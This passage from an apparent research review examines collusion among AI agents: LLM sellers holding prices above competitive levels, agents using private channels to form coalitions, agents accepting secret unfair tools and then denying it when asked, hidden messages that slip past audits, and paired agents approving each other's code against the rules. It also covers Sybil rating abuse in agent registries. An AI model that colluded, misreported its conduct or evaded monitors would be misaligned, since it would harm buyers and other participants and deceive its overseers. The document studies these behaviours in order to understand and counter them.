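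Prices that stay high through inertia are easier to undercut than prices sustained by threats of retaliation. In Lee's market, a seller that drops to $1.50 while three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit by about 70%. The DeepSeek sellers undercut slightly in markets shared with Gemini, charging about six cents less and taking a larger share of the profit, and the Gemini sellers mostly did not respond. Gemini, which pushed prices up, therefore gained less from the higher prices than DeepSeek did.

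Algorithms that learn faster can undercut a language model agent until it abandons a high price. Bichler and colleagues describe a 300-period run in which a Gemini agent competed against coin betting, an algorithm that calculates what every possible price would have earned. Coin betting kept its price just below the agent's and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19, in a market where the cost was 0.10 and buyers would pay up to 0.36.

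An agent that undercuts its rival doesn't always bring prices down, however. In another run, a Gemini agent with the full history faced one that received summaries but could see its rival's prices. The first agent held its price at the ceiling. The second usually matched that price and otherwise went slightly lower, which earned it 66% of the profit. Together they made 98% of the monopoly profit. When Bichler and colleagues put three agents of these two types in one market, prices fell close to cost. Each result comes from a single run, so we can't estimate how often these outcomes occur.

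Mixing models from different suppliers is therefore not a dependable safeguard. There is better evidence for mixing agents' goals or information, but this protects only partly against collusion. When Keppo and colleagues repeated those tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 36% above it when agents differed in patience, and to 42% above it when they differed in information.

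### Does telling agents not to collude work?

Instructing agents not to collude would be the easiest remedy, but the studies disagree sharply about whether it works. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. Garra told DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tried both approaches on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price is $1.47 in all of these markets.

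| Model | Added text | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | A regulator is monitoring the market | $1.73 | $1.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | Your behaviour will be monitored | $1.67 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | Avoid collusion | $1.67 | $1.90 |

The rise in the last row is more likely due to confusion than defiance. The sellers charged more but earned less, with the collusion index falling from 0.44 to 0.19. The same small model also failed to follow other simple instructions. For example, it still made a profit when the researchers told it to minimise profit. They report that instructions against collusion work better with GPT-5.4, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how well each model follows instructions.

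GPT-5-mini has the opposite problem, because its price of $1.04 barely covers a seller's costs and earns about $2 per period, compared with $22 at the competitive price. Agents that were told to care only about current profit, with no mention of collusion, ended up at almost the same price. Without the instruction, the patient agents charged $2.31, which is above the monopoly price and would earn each of them only about $24. The model seems to swing between extremes, so the experiment is better evidence that wording changes its prices than that a ban restores normal competition.

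The type of market may also matter. According to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5 Mini, and found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion. Their sellers chose quantities of several goods and could collude by each withdrawing from a different good. An agent may not recognise that the ban covers this kind of specialisation.

Even if an instruction worked, a company would have to be willing to give it. Companies would be reluctant to impose a ban that cuts their profit by nine tenths, and Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that an outside authority may be unable to check the prompt.

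### Penalties, new sellers and changes inside the model

In Garra's experiments, changing what sellers earn had a larger effect than warning them. The study ran each condition seven times, and the figures here are for the prompt that had produced the higher prices.

- **Damages:** A formula estimated the chance of detection from recent prices, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from the profit that the agent saw. The average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51, although nobody told the agents about the rule.
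- **A new seller:** A third seller that picked random prices between $1.43 and $1.52 brought the agents' average down to $1.33. That is below the new competitive price of $1.39.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a much weaker effect from fines, with the price falling only from $1.67 to $1.64. In that experiment, another copy of the small model decided on the fines, whereas Garra's formula fined overpricing consistently. However, Garra's formula requires the competitive price, which an experimenter can calculate from the demand formula but a regulator of a real market cannot.

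The certification study came closest to the competitive price by altering the model's internal activity. The researchers measured how that activity differed between moments that led to more collusion and moments that led to less, then added or subtracted the difference while the model was reasoning. The collusion index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the change.

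The model's written reasoning did not reveal this change. A judge model rated the reasoning 32% to 34% likely to be collusive at every setting, and a panel of seven judge models did no better. Reading an agent's explanations is therefore a poor way to detect tacit collusion, at least with a model this small. The researchers conclude that regulators should test how agents behave before allowing them to make market decisions. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that these tests would need to cover the whole set-up, including the history and rival prices an agent sees, because the same model can pass with one set-up and fail with another.

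### Petrol stations in Germany

The main evidence from a real market predates language-model agents. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

This comparison makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase either, which suggests that the software affected how stations competed.

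The evidence that the software raised margins is still indirect. The researchers had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Stations also chose whether to adopt, and those that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software. To reduce this bias, the researchers used adoption decisions across each station's brand, which local conditions are less likely to influence. This helps only if brand-wide decisions did not affect a station's margins in some other way.

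The study also cannot show what the software did. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' did, or they may have explored too little to discover that lower prices were more profitable. Differences in repricing speed could also have contributed, since Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that all sellers' prices can rise when some can change theirs faster than others. A supplier serving both stations might also have deliberately coordinated their prices.

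Keppo and colleagues read the finding as a hint that collusion may require similar algorithms. But the researchers inferred only whether a station had adopted software, not which program it used, so two competing stations that had both adopted software could have been running different programs.

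## Collusion outside pricing: agents that communicate, and agents that share a model

The agents in the pricing experiments could not message each other, but agents in a DAO or a marketplace usually can. Many also run the same model, so they may act alike without communicating.

### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. When a bid reached an asking price, the lot sold at the average of the two.

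The sellers ran on GPT-4.1. In ten sessions, each seller could send all the others one message per round. Sellers in another ten sessions could not send messages. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude. Further sessions added a monitor that read the messages and threatened to revoke trading licences, a note from the chief executive threatening to "decommission" sellers with poor margins, or both.

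| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, a monitor and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Another model rated the sellers' private plans for signs of coordination and found significantly more signs when the sellers could talk. Their asking prices also moved closer together. But the difference in trade prices between sellers who could talk and those who couldn't is within the margin of error, and those who could talk earned less on average. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests that they sold about 43 lots, compared with 79 for the silent sellers. They seem to have agreed on prices that buyers often refused.

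Pressure for profit affected prices much more clearly, and the monitor barely reduced this effect. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, because a seller under threat has reason to hold out for a high price even without colluding. The $90 that Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price is also partly a convention, since any price between $80 and $100 lets everyone trade when there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers.

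### A private channel inside a team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents that are supposed to share a goal. Teams of agents assigned software tasks, transferred hospital patients or scheduled meetings. The agents discussed the problem, then each chose an action. A formula gives each agent's part of the team's reward, so the researchers could calculate how much each agent lost by not choosing its best action, given what the others did. A subgroup has a "coalition advantage" if its members lose less on average than the other agents.

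The main test gave two agents a private channel and no instruction to use it against the others. For 11 of 19 models, the pair's advantage was higher than in runs without the channel. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more models would still show an increase by chance about a third of the time. When the pair was told to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

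The experiment is therefore much better evidence that agents can collude when asked than that they collude unasked. The private channel also gave the pair more room to plan, so any gain might come from better teamwork. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues print from the runs without instructions to collude, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes that the two avoid duplicating work.

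In the hospital task, subgroups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than those made up only of department staff. In the scheduling task, several agents repeated the same false claim that a colleague was unavailable, and the other agents' belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number repeating it. This is a concern for reputation systems because one operator could run all the accounts that repeat a claim.

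Auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly. But an audit can miss some collusion, because models can hide messages in ordinary text.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

Agents may also have to decide whether to join a secret alliance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in a game either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints that only the agent and that player would see. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

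Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted the offer nearly every time. The researchers then offered the same tools with a neutral description, and later repeated both offers with four newer models. The table shows acceptance rates in *Liar's Bar*, a four-player bluffing card game.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
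| Ten of the first twelve | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Refusals in the "unfair" columns offer little protection, since someone recruiting agents for a cartel would choose the neutral wording. But the high acceptance rates may overstate how readily agents would cheat in real work. The agents were playing a game of deception, and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer, which made the tool look like part of the rules. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel 52% of the time, down from 100%. When the instructions no longer told agents to maximise their score, it accepted the hints 14% of the time,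 down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel.

Four small open models played *Liar's Bar*, in which a player lays cards face down and says what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. With the private channel, allies challenged 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

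Asking agents afterwards what they did is an unreliable check. In cases where the four newer models had accepted a neutrally described tool, Zeng and Rudzicz asked each agent whether it had done so. When the questioner could see only the agent's public report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

### Making the same choice without talking

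Agents that share a model can often coordinate without communicating. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one.

| Chance that two give the same answer | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
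|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies matched more than twice as often as people when matching was rewarded, but they were much worse at avoiding each other, partly because language models are bad at making random choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models in a two-player game that rewards unpredictability. When the first player's two options were equally good, every model picked the option listed first in at least 96% of its replies. Two copies with the same prompt would therefore make the same choice at least 93% of the time, and reversing the list would change both choices.

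Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

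### How many independent votes a panel contains

The formula for the effective number of independent voters follows from how much averages vary. Let v be the variance of a single vote.

- The average of m independent votes has variance v/m.
- The average of n votes with pairwise correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
- The two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, a thousand models would be worth 2.55 votes, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1/0.391 = 2.56.

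*SynthAVE* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations on other tasks. The last row of the table applies the formula to the correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

| Panel | Task | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 model and prompt combinations (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
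| 10 open models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Quality of chatbot answers | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 3 models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

People share errors too, but less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The studies disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs of models came from different companies.

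The studies also differ on whether a majority vote beats the panel's best member. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best model 71.8%, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 94%. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every member. A panel probably gains most when its members are about equally good, because weaker models that share errors can outvote a stronger one.

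### Do the pricing results carry over to votes, grants and ratings?

The theory of tacit collusion in pricing assumes that sellers meet repeatedly, see each other's prices, can punish a price cut, and earn more by colluding than by competing. The entries in this table are inferences from each mechanism's rules.

| Condition | One-off vote | Recurring public vote | Grant round | Mutual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
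| Repetition | No | Yes | If the same projects return | If partners keep dealing with each other |
| Others' actions visible | Only if ballots are public | Yes | If donations are public | Usually |
| Ability to punish | No | Oppose the other's next proposal | Withhold the next donation | Give a bad rating |
| Gain from coordinating | Only if it changes the result | Passing each other's proposals | A larger subsidy, even in one round | Better scores and more customers |

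In a one-off vote, nobody can threaten to retaliate next time, so a voting pact needs a binding contract or a payment. But agents that share a model could concentrate their votes without a pact. If several candidates would suit them equally well, copies of one model are more likely than people to choose the same one, and could beat a larger group that splits its votes. This is an inference from Ballestero and colleagues' naming game, which was not an election. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) does study elections, but its benchmark tests whether a single model can find the ballot that helps it most, not whether models collude.

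Recurring public votes are closer to the pricing experiments. Suppose Ines and Omar each sponsor a proposal every month. A proposal is worth $300 to its sponsor, costs the other $100, and passes only if both support it.

- If they support each other, each gains $200 a month.
- If Omar takes Ines's vote and then opposes her proposal, he gains $300 that month.
- If she never supports him again, he gains nothing afterwards.

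Omar keeps the bargain if a dollar next month is worth at least 33 cents to him now, by the same calculation as for prices. In a large electorate, two votes rarely change the result, so a pact would need many members. But if a few large token holders can decide a DAO's votes, a pact among them would be enough, and each could see how the others had voted.

The closest experiment is *NomicLaw* (2025), in which language models repeatedly proposed rules and voted on them. When all the agents in a group ran the same model, they voted for those who had previously supported them more often than agents in mixed groups did. They also changed their votes less often, in 43% of consecutive rounds compared with 72% for mixed groups. The same-model sessions did not allow a formal statistical comparison, and returning a vote is not necessarily collusion.

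Agents have also voted on real DAO proposals, but only in simulation. The simulated decisions in *DAO-AI* (2025) matched the actual outcomes about 93% of the time. *Toward Web 4.0* describes what appears to be the same work, covering 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The 93% figure is hard to interpret without the pass rate, because an agent that always voted yes would match every proposal that passed. The agents also had nothing to gain from colluding, because the votes were already over. Some DAOs, including Arbitrum, have considered letting AI agents cast real votes.

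No experiment with language-model agents in a quadratic funding round appears to have been published, so the evidence is entirely theoretical. In one respect, the conditions for collusion are easier to meet than in pricing, because a cartel that shares its proceeds needs neither repetition nor punishment if the matching pool pays in full. A member who withheld a donation would lose money.

Project owners who back each other need repeated funding rounds to sustain the arrangement. In Pasquini's example with two owners, each gains $100 per round by cooperating, or about $191 once by cheating. If cheating ends the arrangement, it lasts only if each owner values a dollar in the next round at 48 cents or more today. If owners notice only half the betrayals, that minimum rises to 65 cents. The arrangement is therefore less likely to last with a project that may not return for another round.

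### Experiments with mutual ratings

Collusion through mutual ratings has the most direct experimental evidence. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated academic conferences in which authors review each other's papers. In the language-model version, 50 agents played ten rounds, and the researchers assigned ten of the agents to two rings of five. Ring members boosted their allies' papers in 83% to 100% of the cases where they had the chance.

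Ring members also marked down outsiders more often than other reviewers did. With a fixed limit on submissions, ring members running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked down outsiders 75% of the times they could, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30% and 13%. Members had a reason to do this because their instructions gave the ring a joint goal. When the researchers told members to count only their own papers, the rates fell to 39% for DeepSeek and 26% for Qwen, still above those of other reviewers.

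The researchers created these rings, so the results show how agents behave inside one, but not whether they would form one unprompted. In other runs, DeepSeek agents chose their own allies and kept 69% to 93% of their pacts, although the game's rules offered alliances as an option.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that approved each other's work. Each agent checked a piece of code and then judged its partner's check. The rules allowed approval only after reading the partner's complete log, but the channel between them was too small to send one. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, and this reward usually favoured approval. With each of the three models tested, pairs learned to approve despite the rule. After a notice that rewards had stopped, both partners still approved in 56%, 100% or 97% of rounds, depending on the model.

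The agents had probably learned that a summary was good enough, although their approvals look like an exchange of favours. When Cahyono replaced one partner with a fresh agent, the newcomer rejected everything once rewards had stopped, but the experienced agent still approved the newcomer's work in 56% to 99% of cases, so it was not punishing a partner that gave nothing back. When complete logs could fit through the channel, experienced agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every pair, whereas a penalty of 10 points for each improper approval had no significant effect.

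How a system assigns raters can matter more than what the agents intend. In Li and colleagues' larger simulation, which used simple numerical agents, each paper had four reviewers. When these were drawn at random from 10,000, a paper from a 20-person ring would have an average of 4 × 19/9,999 = 0.0076 reviewers from the ring, and collusion got only 0.24% of the ring's papers accepted. When reviewers could request particular papers and the organisers granted 30% of allies' requests, collusion got 71% of the ring's papers accepted. About 27% of all papers are accepted anyway, so nearly every paper from the ring would be accepted.

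A larger pool of reviewers dilutes a collusion ring when reviewers are assigned at random, but allies who can choose each other can still do so in a pool of any size. Open marketplaces and agent registries usually let reviewers choose whom to rate, which is like granting every reviewer's request for a particular assignment.

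## Measured abuse in registries of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Reviewers choose which agents to rate. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues traced reviewers' funding on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base to look for forged identities. Their data run from the launch of the registries to May 13, 2026.

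### How agents register and receive ratings

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries: one for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the third. The process has four steps:

1. An operator registers an agent and receives a token that represents it. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can let other wallets manage it.
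2. The owner links the token to a registration file, which describes the agent and can list its services.
3. Any other wallet can post feedback, consisting of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to evidence.
4. A program that wants a score submits a list of reviewers, and the registry returns the average of their numbers.

According to the standard, averaging everyone's feedback invites Sybil attacks. It relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues report that those services do not exist yet.

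The ban on rating one's own agent covers only the wallet addresses of its owner and managers, so an operator can still rate his own agent from a new wallet. The ban also doesn't stop him from giving a rival's agent a very low rating from his existing wallet.

### Many registrations, few working agents

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
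| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. The study's abstract describes the listed services as live, but the analysis counts services declared in a file, so the share that would answer a request may be even lower. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. Reserving an identity before an agent is ready is legitimate, but it makes registrations a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

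The ratings given to placeholders are harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so their reviewers can hardly have been rating a service they found through the registry. Some may have been scoring the owner's wallet for financial risk, a common subject of feedback on that chain.

The three chains hold 155,300 feedback records from 3,767 reviewers. Ramji and colleagues cite this study when they report fewer than 4,000 ratings, but that figure fits the number of reviewers, or the records on Ethereum alone, not the total. There is therefore much more feedback than they report, although it comes from few wallets.

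### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average score must meet before anyone can rely on it. The registry fails all of them.

An average is meaningful only if the numbers measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers use the registry for scores out of 5 and out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Averaging only the entries under a single label doesn't solve this, because reviewers on Ethereum use "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. Even an honest endorsement can lower an agent's average. If one reviewer gives an agent 90 out of 100 and another records 1 for "yes, I vouch for it", the average is 45.5.

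A few hostile ratings must not be able to move an agent's score to an arbitrary value. The registry accepts any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so an attacker can move the average of an agent with n ratings from m to any target τ by adding one rating of (n + 1)τ − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

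Feedback must also reflect a real interaction. At least 98.7% of the records on each chain cite neither a payment nor a task. Reviewers might have left out this evidence, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This doesn't prove that the rest invented their ratings, since a reviewer can pay from another wallet or, without paying, test whether a service is reachable.

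Finally, manipulation must cost more than it earns. One rating can lift the median agent's score above 90 or ruin it, so an attack costs the fee for one record: $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the median agent with payments the researchers could trace to it had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of an attack. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, and a false score earns nothing unless somebody relies on it, but with fees this low even a tiny gain would cover the cost.

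### How the study flagged reviewers

Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers by tracing the money that each new wallet needs for transaction fees:

1. They found the first address that had sent each reviewer money for fees.
2. If that address belonged to another reviewer, they looked up its first funder too, and put everyone who led back to the same source in one group.
3. They merged groups across chains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.
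4. They left out funders that were smart contracts, because these are often shared infrastructure.

They flagged reviewers who shared a source and recalculated each agent's score without their feedback.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

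Another table in the study puts the last row at 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, which leaves the overall picture unchanged.

The researchers did not use behaviour to flag groups. They examined it afterwards and found two patterns. Some groups repeatedly rated the same few agents. On Ethereum, nine reviewers who shared a funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. Other groups rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels.

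In the clearest sweep, on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Because the flagging rule ignores smart contracts, it would have missed this group unless the wallets were connected in some other way.

### How many flagged reviewers could be innocent

A shared funder doesn't prove that two reviewers have the same controller. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can have the same first funder, and exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets, which the rule does not exclude. Xiong and colleagues describe no step for removing exchanges and don't estimate how many reviewers they flagged wrongly.

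The study found platforms that manage identities in bulk for others. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If such a platform also put a few cents into each customer's wallet to cover their first fees, the method would again treat all the customers who wrote reviews as one group.

Some flagged reviewers seem to have cited real purchases. On Base, 770 records cited a payment, and 669 of those contain a payment code that matches a blockchain transaction. The method flagged 713 of the 770, so at least 612 flagged records cite a payment that took place. The operators may have paid themselves, or the reviewers may have copied other people's payment codes, but genuine customers with wallets from the same platform would look the same.

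The pattern of ratings helps separate these explanations. Genuine customers should mostly rate agents that offer something. On Base, flagged feedback reached 94% of the rated agents with a listed service and 98.5% of those with no link to a file, which looks much more like automated rating than the work of real customers. On Ethereum, it reached 81% of rated agents with a listed service but only 9% of those with no link. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers there target the agents people are most likely to choose, but real customers would produce the same difference. Flagged reviewers on Ethereum also wrote about three records each, compared with about eleven for the others. The 73.5% figure for Ethereum is therefore the least convincing of the three.

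The best evidence of common control comes from BSC. Twenty wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback on the chain, including 6,295 in one 24-hour period. Their purpose is less clear. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases, which is unusual if the aim was to promote agents. Where BSC agents had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged records lowered the score by a median of 9 points. An automated rating service using several wallets could produce this pattern without any intent to deceive, but readers who took the wallets for 20 independent reviewers would still be misled.

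On Ethereum, flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points, but that figure is hard to interpret because reviewers use different scales. Some record a 1 to mean that an agent is reachable. If an agent has one such record and a flagged score of 90, removing the 90 cuts its average from 45.5 to 1, even if the 90 was honest.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. They also propose several changes to the ratings. The right-hand column of the table gives the likely weakness of each change when used alone, inferred from how it works.

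| Proposed change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|
| Give each label a fixed unit and range | Forgers can post many ratings within the range |
| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | Forgers can outnumber honest reviewers with new wallets |
| Require proof of a payment or task | Operators can pay their own agents and keep the money |
| Make reviewers post a deposit that they lose after a successful dispute | Somebody has to judge the dispute |
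| Limit the influence of reviewers with the same funder | Forgers can fund wallets through different sources, while customers of one exchange lose influence |

Better ways of averaging ratings give little protection while wallets are free to create, as the most-rated agent shows. If the registry limited scores to between 0 and 100, an attacker would need 171 ratings of zero to bring that agent's average below 90, which would cost about 46 cents on Base. If the registry also used the median instead of the mean, and nearly all the existing ratings were close to 100, the attacker would need about 1,550 zeros. Those would cost roughly $4, plus the fees for funding new wallets if each wallet could rate only once.

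Weighting feedback by payments is more promising if it counts only payments to providers the reader already uses, as in Anduin. Deposits are more contentious. A commenter in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum argues that a deposit without a way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses, and that one fixed scheme would not suit such varied agents.

These recommendations do not appear to be in the standard yet. *AgentValve* (October 2026) still calls ERC-8004 a proposed standard, and the study's October 20 revision still addresses its advice to the next version. Some developers have made their own changes. One modified copy of the registry limits scores to between 0 and 100, and the service Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own.

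Other proposals add to the standard without revising it. *ERC-8126* would add a way to verify agents. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different chains, so that the agent could not escape a penalty by unlinking the identity that incurred it. That would make whitewashing harder for agents with linked identities, but it wouldn't stop an operator from starting again with a new, unlinked agent.

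### Many owners on BSC, or many wallets?

Ownership of agents can be more concentrated than it looks from wallet data, because one operator can use many wallets. Ownership looks widely spread on BSC, where the largest recipient of new registrations that the study lists received 3,200 agents, or 3.5% of the chain's total. The equivalent figures are 7.7% on Ethereum and 13.7% on Base. Suppose 1,000 people own one agent each and an operator keeps another 1,000 in one wallet. That wallet holds half of all agents, but if the operator moves them to 1,000 wallets, with one agent in each, ownership looks perfectly equal.

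There is some reason to suspect this on BSC. The same description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents. Almost all of them are on BSC, where they make up roughly half of registrations. One operator with tens of thousands of wallets could have created them, or many customers could have used a registration tool that gave them all the same default text.

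A more refined measure of inequality would not settle the question. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting accounts can push measured inequality in either direction. If two people own 10 units each, the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is 0. If one of them splits her holding into accounts of 9 and 1, it rises to 0.3. The paper also proves that any measure unaffected by splitting can depend only on the total amount owned, so it cannot show how evenly people share that total. Tracing who first funded the wallets that own the agents would be a better test, though it carries the same risk of mistaking a platform's customers for one person.

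### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

About 17,000 owners were behind the 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. The count comes from a leaked database rather than a public ledger. Wiz found the database open to anyone on January 31, 2026. By February 5 the site was reporting more than 1.6 million agents, according to Fortune (2026).

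Moltbook did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a simple script could have created millions. It also could not tell whether an agent was an AI, and people could post as agents by sending an ordinary web request. These weaknesses made forgery easy, but the ratio of agents to owners does not show how much took place.

A typical owner may have had far fewer agents than the average of 88. The average would be the same if 16,999 owners had two each and one owner had a script that registered 1,466,000. The number of owners is also uncertain, because Wiz counted owner records, which contained email addresses and social media names, and one person can have several of each. Owners claimed their agents with a separate code, so some agents may never have had an owner on record.

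Running many agents is not dishonest in itself. One person can use 88 agents for different jobs without deceiving anyone, as long as the site doesn't present them as 88 people. Wiz suggests that Moltbook's ratio of 88 agents per person probably reflects how new such sites are, rather than a flaw.

Moltbook let agents vote on posts and earn a reputation score called karma, so one owner's 88 agents could count as 88 supporters of a post. Counting one vote per owner would correct this without limiting how many agents anyone runs, provided the site could tell when two owner accounts belonged to the same person. Moltbook's scores would still have been unreliable at the time. Wiz was able to edit other users' posts and says the open database cast doubt on the votes and karma too.

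## Live votes and grant rounds with AI voters and fake donors

Votes on Moltbook had low stakes, but Arbitrum's DAO, which governs a blockchain network built on Ethereum, let AI agents direct 7 million of its voting tokens, worth roughly $3.5 million.

### A pool of borrowed votes

The pool was first planned for human voters. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) proposed that the Arbitrum DAO lend 7 million tokens for a year to a pool that anyone could join with a free pass. Members would vote among themselves on each Arbitrum proposal, and the pool would then cast all its tokens for the winning option. Each vote carried more weight when fewer members took part. With 15 voters, each directed the equivalent of 467,000 tokens without owning any.

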